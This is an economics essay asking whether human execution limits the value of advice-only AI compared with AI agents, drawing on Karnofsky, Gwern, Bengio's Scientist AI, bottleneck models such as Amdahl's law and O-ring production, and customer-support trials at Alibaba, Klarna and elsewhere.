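# Does human execution limit the economic value of AI that only gives advice?

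## What advice-only AI is and why human execution might limit its value

Advice-only AI answers questions, explains, predicts or recommends, but takes no action outside the conversation. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or operating equipment. Older texts call advice-only systems "tool AI", and some economists call them "non-autonomous AI". Much of the interest in them comes from people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, since a system that cannot act has fewer ways to do damage. People disagree about how much economic value such a system would have. Human execution might limit that value because people have to do everything other than give the advice, and they may be slow, busy or not very good at the job.

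Suppose a manufacturer has to renew its contract for metal castings. An advice-only AI can go through old invoices and delivery records, estimate what the castings cost the supplier to make, recommend an opening offer and a walk-away price, and draft the email. The purchasing manager then sends the email, negotiates by phone and signs the contract. An AI agent would send the email itself, answer the counter-offers, sign the contract and enter the order in the firm's system. Both systems might have the same information about castings. The gap between them is narrow when the product is a text, because a good draft is most of the product, and wide when somebody still has to make a physical object.

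The manager's job can be split into four parts. *Information* means the facts and probabilities relevant to the choice, such as the supplier's costs or the chance that a rival will quote less. *Judgment* means deciding which problem to work on and how much each possible outcome is worth, such as whether a 2% lower price makes up for an extra week's delivery time. *Execution* means carrying out the chosen action, by hand, by speech or on a computer. *Checking* means reviewing the advice before anyone acts on it and the result afterwards. Advice-only AI mainly supplies information. It can help with judgment and checking, but it leaves all the execution to people. Its value also depends on *take-up*, or whether people understand the advice, believe it and act on it.

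### Tool AI and the argument for agents

Holden Karnofsky discussed the idea of tool AI in a published 2011 conversation, then set it out more concisely in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the charity neglected the difference between tools and agents.

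Karnofsky described a tool AI and an agent AI as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. His usual example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ask for another. Since programmers can usually separate the two steps, he expected that they could build even a very advanced AI as a tool, which he thought could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

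Karnofsky based the "useful" half of that claim on the record of software up to 2012, nearly all of which ran as a tool or could have. That record is decent evidence that programmers can leave out the execution step, but weak evidence about how much value is lost when they do, since a driver with Google Maps still has to drive. Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring ordinary caution and that the remedy was security measures to stop them, but he did not dispute that agents would give them an advantage. He also expected people to stop reviewing particular data-gathering steps once those steps had proved reliable, so even his tool would have taken some steps without waiting for a person.

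In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen disputes the economic case for advice-only AI, starting from Amdahl's law. Under this rule about parallel computers, however fast some steps of a process become, the whole process still has to wait for the others. A person who reviews and carries out an AI's recommendations is one of those other steps. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the trading speed.

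A further claim is that the benefit of removing the person grows as the AI improves. In a hypothetical process where the AI and the person each take one second per decision, removing the person doubles the speed. If the AI improves until it needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast. Gwern argues that at that point a firm may well replace the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects, as long as it is much cheaper or faster.

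Gwern extends this reasoning from delay to human mistakes. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings. People who mostly follow a machine also lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who rely on satellite navigation.

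The last step in the argument is that customers want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A traveller, for example, wants to reach the destination without driving. Gwern acknowledges that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist, so buyers will prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse.

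How far this argument applies depends on the work. High-frequency trading firms compete on speed, and a correct order that arrives late may be worthless. Speed matters less in most jobs. In the example with the one-second overseer, removing the person saved one second per decision both before and after the program improved. The speedup from removing the person grew from twofold to elevenfold, but a firm profits from that increase only if it has many more decisions worth making. A trading firm does, but a manufacturer that renews its castings contract once a year does not. The chess example is harder to dismiss, because the person made the moves worse as well as slower. But chess has a fixed goal and no hidden information, while a purchasing manager may know something the program doesn't, such as that the supplier's best engineer is about to leave. Gwern's own reading list includes Drexler's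 *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that tool AI for narrow fields will win out economically.

Gwern's second argument is that an AI that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to compute will learn more than one that passively receives a fixed set of data. An agent can also do whatever an advice-only AI can, because it can decline to act. If this is right, advice-only AI might give worse advice as well as leaving the work undone, which would matter even if people could easily carry out the advice. But the argument is mostly about how developers train a system, while the definition used here covers what the finished system may do. A developer could train an AI through millions of actions in simulated environments and then sell it as an adviser with no access to anything beyond the conversation.

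Two later texts make the bottleneck argument more quantitative. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies Amdahl's law to office work in general. If a quarter of a job cannot be sped up, the largest possible gain is fourfold, and if only a tenth cannot, it is tenfold. The forecast therefore depends on the share of the work that has to stay human. The essay treats that share as independent of the technology, which seems doubtful here. Advice-only AI leaves all of the execution to people by definition, and an AI agent does not, so the share depends on which of them the firm uses.

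Jacky Liang (2026) places the bottleneck in human judgment and checking rather than in execution. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, some of which are "novel", meaning that the AI's prior knowledge does not cover them and a person has to decide. Liang assumes that the effort of specifying the task, verifying the work and correcting errors grows with the size of the task. Under these assumptions, human effort either rises in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. A better AI reduces the human effort per unit of work but does not change that pattern. These results come from a stylised model, not from measurements. If Liang is right, though, part of the limit that people attribute to execution comes from judgment and checking, and an AI agent would face the same limit.

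### Scientist AI

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and colleagues (2025), proposed a much more detailed design for an AI that does not act, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its *world model* generates theories of cause and effect that could explain its observations, and weights each theory by how probable it is given the data. Its *inference machine* then uses all the weighted theories together to answer questions.

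The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. For the castings contract, the question might be how the supplier will respond to an offer 4% below last year's price, given its order book. If the candidate answer were that it will accept, the machine would return a number such as 0.6. The system keeps no memory between queries and has no goal that its answers could serve. Of the four parts of a job, it supplies information and very little else. The manager still has to think of the question, decide how much a broken-off negotiation would cost the firm, and make the call.

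Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses:

- **Helping human scientists.** The system would propose competing theories and then suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would perform or simulate the experiments and feed the new data back.
- **Guarding AI agents.** Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and if the figure exceeds a threshold, surrounding software would block the action.
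- **Research on safer AI.** Scientists would use its answers to work out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely, and if so how.

Only the first of these tests the value of pure advice. Bengio and colleagues say it could "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", and they cite protein structure prediction as a success that needed no agent. That example supports the claim that an AI can produce valuable scientific information without acting, but it doesn't show how much faster a whole research programme goes when people still have to run every experiment. The guardrail's economic value comes largely from agents, because a firm would pay for it in order to let another AI act.

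Bengio and colleagues also describe how easily someone could turn an advice-only system into an agent. They would only need to automate the loop of asking the system how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer, reporting what happened and asking again. The paper warns that people might do this for military or economic purposes. That warning makes sense only if acting has some value that advice alone does not.

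Bengio's public statements support the same conclusion. At Davos in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports, he said of the companies' investment in agents, "That's where they can make the fast buck." *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk he gave that April (Bengio, 2025), already presented non-agentic AI as a possible path towards safe agents. By 2026 he had made this an explicit part of the plan, telling the World Economic Forum (2026) that honest question-answering comes first and that in the long run he hopes for systems "able to act in the world" with an internal inhibition against defying people's wishes.

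In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 16 April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio conceded that agents are what the world is "demanding and building". His next step after the guardrail is therefore an agentic Scientist AI. It would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. He also thinks this approach might prove more capable than current training methods. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that if it were true, the companies would be spending more on it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their existing methods.

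So Bengio, the best-known advocate of non-agentic AI, does not claim that advice will satisfy the market. His concession is evidence about what buyers ask for and what companies will find profitable soon, but it doesn't show how much good advice would be worth to a firm that had nothing else. Scientist AI also has no commercial record. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop it, had raised about $35 million in philanthropic funding by the time of the interview, but a full-scale model would need billions.

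### Two claims in testable form

**Claim (a) is that the human share of the work caps the gains from better advice.** On this view, output should rise as advice improves, then level off because people have limited hours for the remaining steps. Letting the AI execute those steps should make output rise again. The claim would be doubtful if better advice kept increasing the value of the work while the human steps took as long as before.

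**Claim (b) is that gains depend on how much better the chosen action is, and that firms can pay for the labor to carry it out.** The relevant measure is the difference between the outcome with the advice and the outcome without it. The claim fails if people already knew the best action, if they don't follow the advice, or if extra labor isn't available at close to the usual price.

The castings contract shows how much an AI's estimated value can depend on which of the two claims is used. All the figures are invented. Suppose the contract is worth €2 million a year, the manager's time costs €60 an hour, and the hours divide as follows:

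| Part of the job | No AI | Advice-only AI | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Judgment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Checking | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total hours** | **40** | **24** | **12** |

The manager works 1.7 times as fast with the adviser and 3.3 times as fast with the agent, or about twice as fast with the agent as with the adviser. But suppose better information about the supplier's costs also lowers the price by 3%, whichever AI provides it. That saves €60,000 a year. The hours saved are worth €960 with the adviser and €1,680 with the agent, so the agent's total value is only about 1% higher. Even that advantage could disappear if somebody had to spend 12 extra hours checking what the agent had signed.

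If the same €2 million covers 5,000 small orders that each take half an hour to place, a 3% better price still saves €60,000, but placing the orders costs €150,000 in staff time. An agent that placed them reliably would be worth far more than the advice.

Both claims can therefore be true of the same job, since one is about hours and the other is about the value of the outcome. They conflict when execution is scarce as well as slow, for example when the firm cannot hire the skilled negotiator it needs, or when the only person with authority to sign does not trust the estimate. Better advice then adds no value until someone is able and willing to act on it.

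## Three ways to calculate a bottleneck

Three standard formulas show how much a process gains when only some of its steps improve. Amdahl's law uses the hours each step takes, the O-ring model multiplies together the quality of each step, and the weak-link formula depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They can give very different results for the same job, partly because they rest on different assumptions about what people do with the time AI saves.

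### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes T hours, and AI makes a share p of that work f times as fast. That share now takes pT/f hours, while the rest still takes (1−p)T. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/f}$$

As f grows, p/f shrinks towards zero, so the speedup approaches 1/(1−p) but never exceeds it.

A 100-hour project might consist of 30 hours of analysis and 70 hours of execution. If advice-only AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 73 hours, a speedup of 1.37. If the analysis becomes instant, the project takes 70 hours, a speedup of 1.43. After the first tenfold improvement, a much better AI adds very little. If the project instead has 95 hours of analysis and 5 of execution, the tenfold improvement gives a speedup of 6.9 and instant analysis gives 20, so a better AI would still be worth a lot.

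Amdahl's law treats execution as a fixed number of hours, but in practice advice can often reduce it. Suppose the 70 hours go into five prototypes that take 14 hours each, and better analysis shows the engineers which two are worth building. Execution falls to 28 hours, and with instant analysis the project runs 3.6 times as fast. The law's arithmetic still holds, but setting p at 30% because analysis used to take 30 hours would greatly underestimate the speedup, since the advice removed 72 of the 100 hours.

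Hours may also be the wrong measure. If an analyst costs €100 an hour and a technician €20, the original project's analysis costs €3,000 and its execution €1,400. Free analysis cuts the total from €4,400 to €1,400, so the firm gets 3.1 times as much work for its money, although it finishes the project only 1.43 times as fast. If the deadline matters more than the cost, the firm can hire a second technician and finish the execution in 35 hours, provided two people can divide the work.

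Amdahl's law compares two ways of producing the same output, so its biggest omission is advice that changes which project people do or how well they do it. Suppose the team was about to spend its 100 hours on a project worth €10,000, and the AI points out another that takes the same 70 hours of execution but is worth €30,000. The value per hour of human work rises from €100 to about €430, or 4.3 times. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.43. The remaining factor of 3 comes from choosing a better project. This is the gain in claim (b), and the number of hours doesn't limit it.

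### O-ring production

Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, published in 1993, deals with how well people do the work. It takes its name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In O-ring production the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole:

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Each q lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the share of the product's full value that remains after that step. Ten steps at quality 0.9 give 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If AI perfects three of them, the result is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, a gain of 37%. Any further gain requires improving the other seven steps.

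The percentage gain does not depend on how well people perform those other steps, but the absolute gain does. If the seven human steps had a quality of 0.5 instead of 0.9, perfecting the three advised steps would still raise output by 37%, but it would add only 0.002 to the value of the product, compared with 0.13 when the human steps have a quality of 0.9. Poor execution can therefore make good advice nearly worthless even when the percentage gain is large.

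The same calculation can also show a large gain from better advice. If the three advised steps started at 0.5 and the seven human steps at 0.9, raising the advised steps to 1 would increase output eightfold. The phrase "weakest link" is slightly misleading, because a 10% improvement in any step raises the product by 10%, and a weak step matters more because it has more room to improve.

Better advice also makes better execution more valuable. With all ten steps at 0.9, perfecting one human step adds 0.039 to the output. Once AI has perfected three other steps, the same improvement adds 0.053. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor makes the general point that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. The same holds when different people do the steps. *Automation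 Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model to firms whose workers each do two tasks, and multiplies the workers' outputs together, so a tool that helps one worker also raises the value of a colleague's work.

Kremer's formula needs to be adjusted for how often staff follow the advice. If they follow it in eight projects out of ten and otherwise work as before, the average gain in the ten-step example falls from 37% to 30%. The basic formula also leaves out time, so in the formula an employee who no longer has to do three of the steps does not get any better at the other seven.

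### When the worker has more time for the rest

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add time to the model. A job has n tasks whose qualities multiply, and the worker has h hours to divide among them. A task that gets x hours has quality ax, where a measures how productive the worker is. Since the tasks are all alike, the best plan is to spend h/n hours on each, which gives an output of

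$$Y_0 = \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n}$$

The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at fixed quality θ for a price r. As Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains, a worker who loses k tasks to machines then spreads all h hours over the n−k that remain:

$$Y_k = \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Setting Y_k above Y_0 and rearranging shows when automation raises output:

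$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

The term ah/n is the quality of the worker's own work before automation, and the factor after it is less than 1. So automating a task can raise output even if the machine does it worse than the worker did, because the worker then does the other tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

As an example, take four tasks, 40 hours and a = 0.1, so that ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1. In this model, unlike Kremer's, quality is an index that can exceed 1. Suppose the machine's quality is also 1, the same as the worker achieved before.

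| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Total output | Output added by one more hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |

Automating one task more than doubles output, even though the machine does that task no better than the worker did. A machine with a quality of 0.42 would keep output unchanged.

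Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model, and the table illustrates all of them:

- **The return on automating one task depends on which others the firm has automated.** Automating one task adds 1.37 to output, and automating another adds 1.63.
- **Firms may have to automate several tasks at once.** If each unit of output sells for €1 and each machine costs €1.45, one machine loses 8 cents but two together make a profit of 10 cents. Adoption can therefore come in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also finds jumps of this kind, but from the order of the tasks.
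- **Workers' income can rise under partial automation.** With two tasks automated, an extra hour of work is worth twice as much as before. With three automated, it is back to its original value.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and so has more attention for a difficult negotiation. He adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once the firm could credibly automate the whole job.

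The gains in the table depend heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A worker who has 13 hours for a task instead of 10 may not do it a third better. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating one task would raise output by 54% rather than 137%. The worker may also spend the freed hours on something other than the most valuable task. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) studies workers who voluntarily put extra time into tasks they find attractive, which can change the mix of work without changing the wage bill.

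### What changes if AI only advises

In this model the machine takes over the whole task, but a worker using advice-only AI still has to spend some time on it. How much output rises depends on whether the advice makes each hour more productive or reduces the hours the task needs.

Suppose first that advice makes an hour spent on one of the four tasks b times as productive, without shortening the task. Output then rises by a factor of b, but the best plan is still to spend ten hours on each task. This is because when qualities multiply, a 1% increase in the time spent on a task raises output by 1%, however good the work on that task already is. The focus mechanism therefore doesn't operate, and b would have to be 2.37 to match the table's gain from automating one task.

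Suppose the task consists of six hours of analysis and four of execution, and the advice replaces the analysis without any loss of quality. The worker then has 36 hours for the other three tasks, or 12 each, so output rises to 1.2³, or 1.73. An AI agent that did the whole task equally well would raise it to 2.37. The focus mechanism still helps a firm with advice-only AI, but it helps less because the worker still spends four hours on execution.

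Checking the advice can use up much of the time it saves. If the worker needs two hours to read and check it, output rises only to 1.46, and if this takes six hours, the gain disappears. An agent's work also needs checking, so whether an agent is better depends on how many hours each system saves after checking. Advice may also improve the quality of the advised task. If it makes that task 1.4 times as good, output reaches 2.42, slightly more than if an agent did the task at the old standard. An agent with the same information would still produce more if it could execute as well as the worker and needed no more checking.

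### Weak links

In Kremer's model, a step can be no better than perfect. Many tasks have no such limit, since a firm can always buy more software or commission more analysis. How much the extra analysis helps when everything else stays the same depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are weak links, meaning the scarcest one limits output.

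The usual production function with a constant elasticity, for an amount of analysis A and an amount of everything else E, is

$$Y^{\rho} = \alpha A^{\rho} + \beta E^{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here α and β are weights, and ρ is negative when σ is below 1. In a competitive market, where each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the share of total cost spent on analysis is s = αA^ρ/Y^ρ. Everything else accounts for the remaining 1−s.

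Suppose AI supplies analysis without limit. As A grows, A^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative. Only the term for everything else is left, and it equals (1−s)Y^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ, which is σ/(σ−1), gives the new output relative to the old:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = (1-s)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive this result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* as groundwork for their growth simulations. At σ = 0.5 it reduces to 1/(1−s), so when s is small, output rises by roughly s, the share of cost that went on the unlimited task. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used an example based on this in a talk, calculating in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that because software makes up 2% of US GDP, an unlimited supply of it would make the country just 2% richer.

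The answer depends heavily on σ. The last two columns of the table show the same idea applied to a project in which analysis is 30% of the cost. In the last column, the people who used to do the analysis can also move to the other tasks.

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of cost) | Unlimited analysis (30% of cost), other tasks fixed | Unlimited analysis (30% of cost), freed labor moves |
|---|---|---|---|
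| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.13 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.92 | 4.16 |
| Near 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

When σ is near 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions. If every project needs exactly one analysis, a thousand spare analyses add nothing. As σ approaches 1, the gain from unlimited software grows very fast. It would raise GDP by 20% at σ = 0.9 and by 47% at σ = 0.95. At σ = 1, an unlimited amount of any one task makes output infinite. Assuming σ = 1 therefore means assuming there are no bottlenecks. Autor (2026) makes this point in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* about a model of explosive growth by Davidson and colleagues, which sets σ = 1 for the tasks within each sector.

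Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which puts the gain from unlimited software at about 0.9%, less than half of Jones's 2%. They base this value on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A review of those studies found a mean estimate of 0.3, and two other papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can also change which tasks they automate. They also point out that computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite enormous growth in computing power. We would expect such a fall if extra computing does little to replace other inputs.

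This is reasonable evidence that σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't measure how well advice can replace execution in a particular job. A sales team with a better list of likely buyers may need far fewer calls, but a bricklayer with better drawings still has to lay every brick. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in prices and technology, and nobody has observed what happens when analysis becomes unlimited.

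The table's last column shows how much the result depends on what the freed workers do. If all the inputs are labor and the analysts can do the other tasks as well as anyone else, the other tasks get 1/(1−s) times as much labor as before. Output rises by that factor too, so the total gain becomes

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti find the same exponent in their calculation of how labor productivity rises as automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. When σ is near 0, the formula becomes 1/(1−s), which is Amdahl's law. As a limit on output, Amdahl's ceiling of 1.43 for the 100-hour project therefore corresponds to a case where extra analysis alone adds nothing and the whole gain comes from analysts who switch to execution.

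Few real analysts could do that overnight. Someone who forecasts metal prices may not be useful in a foundry, and in that case the column with the other tasks fixed is more accurate. But a single firm that can hire more foundry workers at the usual wage can expand execution beyond what its own analysts could provide, so its total output can rise further than in either column. The gain then depends on whether the extra output is worth more than the extra wages.

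### Which step is scarce

To use any of these formulas, somebody first has to decide which steps the AI improves and which stay as they were. The unchanged steps may involve judgment rather than manual work. In an example from the abstract of Jones's essay (2026), computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Judgment is then the scarce step, as in Liang's model. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds land, natural resources, and organisational and political change as possible limits, and giving an AI agent access to a firm's email and bank account would not increase the supply of land.

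The step that takes the most hours may not be the bottleneck if another step depends on scarcer labor. A project may need 70 hours of routine assembly, which an agency can staff tomorrow, and 5 hours from the only engineer allowed to certify the result, who has no free time until March. Faster assembly would not finish the project sooner, but advice that saved the engineer two hours could be very valuable.

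Prices are a better guide than hours, because they show what people will pay for a little more of each step. If firms pay far more for a good recommendation than for the labor to carry it out, recommendations are probably scarcer. But those prices are from before AI. Once good recommendations are cheap, one more may add little, and execution, checking, or persuading people to act may become the scarce step. Imas expects something like this for management consultants, who could spend less time on data analysis and slides and more on winning their clients' support for a plan.

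Gans concludes that no single model will fit every setting and that researchers have to work out which mechanism matters in each. He asks for records of how much time workers spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, and measures of how well they do the remaining tasks. Time records alone would show whether people were working faster, but not whether the freed hours had improved the rest of their work.

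## Customer support and job interviews

In customer support, taking action usually means sending a message. An AI can draft the message for an employee to send or send it itself, and economists have studied both arrangements in large companies. If human execution limits the value of advice, letting the AI send the messages itself should bring a clear further gain.

### AI that suggests what to say

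*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on suggestions. It covers 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. During chats, an AI system suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Only the employees saw the suggestions, and they could send, edit or ignore them, so the AI's role was close to purely advisory. The supplier had built the system on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which was very old by 2026, and had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

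The company introduced the system mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each employee had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two trainers ran the sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout to compare employees who had just gained access with others who hadn't. Managers chose who went first, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from a randomised trial. But the estimated gain was no smaller when the economists used the date an employee's team first got access instead of the employee's own date.

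Before they had the AI, employees resolved 1.97 problems an hour. Access raised this by 0.30, or about 15%. The average chat became 3.7 minutes, or about 9%, shorter, and employees handled more chats at once. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The gain varied widely between employees. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New employees with the AI performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. (In the first version of the paper, published in 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices.) These results fit the prediction of the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs that advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable most.

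Execution doesn't explain this pattern well, since every employee could easily send a suggested reply. The best employees probably gained little because the AI had learned from people like them, so its suggestions contained what they already knew. That is one of the conditions under which claim (b) fails.

Productivity gains also varied with how often employees followed the suggestions, which was only 38% of the time on average. The fifth of employees who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month still became about 10% more productive, compared with nearly 25% for the fifth who followed the most. Some of that difference may arise because the employees who found the suggestions most useful also followed them most often. Following more suggestions is not always better either, because the most skilled employees came to follow more of them over time even though the quality of their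 chats had declined.

Gwern expects people who mostly follow a machine to lose the skill to correct it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence against this. When the AI system broke down, employees who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it, and the improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are noisy. If they are right, part of the value of advice is the skill employees keep from it, which they are less likely to gain when an AI agent handles the chat alone.

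A later trial in China found a much smaller gain in speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a randomly chosen half had access to an AI that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Access shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem.

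This is partly because identifying the problem took only 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat. By Amdahl's law, identifying it instantly would make the chat at most 1.08 times as fast. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting. Customers' delays in replying added up to 261 seconds per chat, and workers often needed the seller or an internal system to approve a refund or exchange. Ni and colleagues say the AI didn't resolve more problems because it couldn't change Alibaba's rules about what a worker may offer.

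This limit is real, but much of it would also apply to an AI agent. The workers' own delays came to 171 seconds per chat. An agent that replied instantly would make the chat about 1.6 times as fast, but it would still have to wait for the customer. To resolve more problems, it would need either better solutions within the existing rules or the authority to go beyond them.

As at the American company, the best workers did not benefit. Among the fifth with the highest ratings before the trial, access to the AI lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and customers returned with the same problem slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suggest that the AI made execution worse by disrupting how these workers handled several chats at once. Those who used it spent more time away from each chat in its later stages and answered more slowly when they came back. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

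### AI that handles the whole conversation

In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent on the same site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, a 17-day randomised trial with 647 support workers. For about half of them, the agent took over a small set of standardised chats, asked the customer questions and carried out the usual procedure. A worker supervised each chat and could step in at any time. Software also handed a chat to the worker when the customer became frustrated or the problem was beyond the agent's abilities.

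The two Alibaba trials are the closest available match between advice and action:

| | AI suggests, person sends | AI runs the chat, person supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chats involved | Workers used suggestions in 22% | 6% were suitable for the AI |
| Length of all chats | 1% shorter | 3% shorter |
| Length of the chats involved | About 4% shorter | About 15% shorter |
| Customer rating of those chats (out of 5) | Up 0.18 | Down 0.41 |
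| Repeat contacts about the same problem | No clear change | No clear change |

As claim (a) predicts, the agent saved about three times as much time across all chats, even though it worked on far fewer of them. But customers liked the agent's chats less, and it was no better at solving their problems. It may have been slightly worse. In a second analysis, which grouped the data by hour instead of by day, Wang and colleagues found 2.5 percentage points more repeat contacts in the chats suitable for the AI.

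The agent's average combines very different outcomes. The AI finished 35% of its chats without help, and these were about 48% shorter than similar chats handled by people. (Wang and colleagues give 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms.) Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower but didn't come back more often, so the AI's manner may have bothered them more than its solutions.

In the other 65%, a person had to take over, and the chat lasted longer than if a person had handled it from the start. When the AI had reached the limit of its abilities, the chat took about 21% longer but the quality did not suffer. When the customer was already frustrated, it took about 50% longer, the rating fell by 0.93 points and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points. Workers also put less effort into these chats, perhaps because they thought it was too late to fix them. This resembles O-ring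 production, since a bad start to the chat reduced what even a competent person could achieve afterward.

The AI finished only about 2% of chats alone, so the direct saving could not have been large. Chat length is also a poor measure of labor, because a worker may spend almost no time on a chat that the AI runs by itself, however long it lasts. The agent's advantage in working hours could therefore be larger than the table suggests, or smaller if supervision takes a lot of attention.

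One result from the trial suggests that workers had spare attention. In the chats they still handled themselves, workers with the AI agent switched away less often, finished about 2% faster and earned ratings 0.09 points higher. This looks like the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where automating one task helps workers do the rest better. The effect is modest, but those chats were 94% of the total, so it probably accounts for more than half of the time saved.

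Companies themselves report much bigger savings, but without a control group. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a support chatbot based on OpenAI's technology in 2024. According to *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026), a round-up by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti of firms that brought staff back after turning to AI, Klarna claimed that the chatbot handled 2.3 million enquiries in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time employees and projected about $40 million in annual profit from the chatbot.

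In 2025 Klarna began to hire support staff again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. But Klarna kept the chatbot for routine questions, and Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski still expects the whole company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030. The rehiring suggests that Klarna had given the AI too many difficult cases, but it doesn't show that the company would have done better with an AI that only advised its staff.

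Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 support jobs because a bot would answer calls, but Vedomosti reports that call volume then rose. In August the bank admitted its mistake and offered to let the employees stay.

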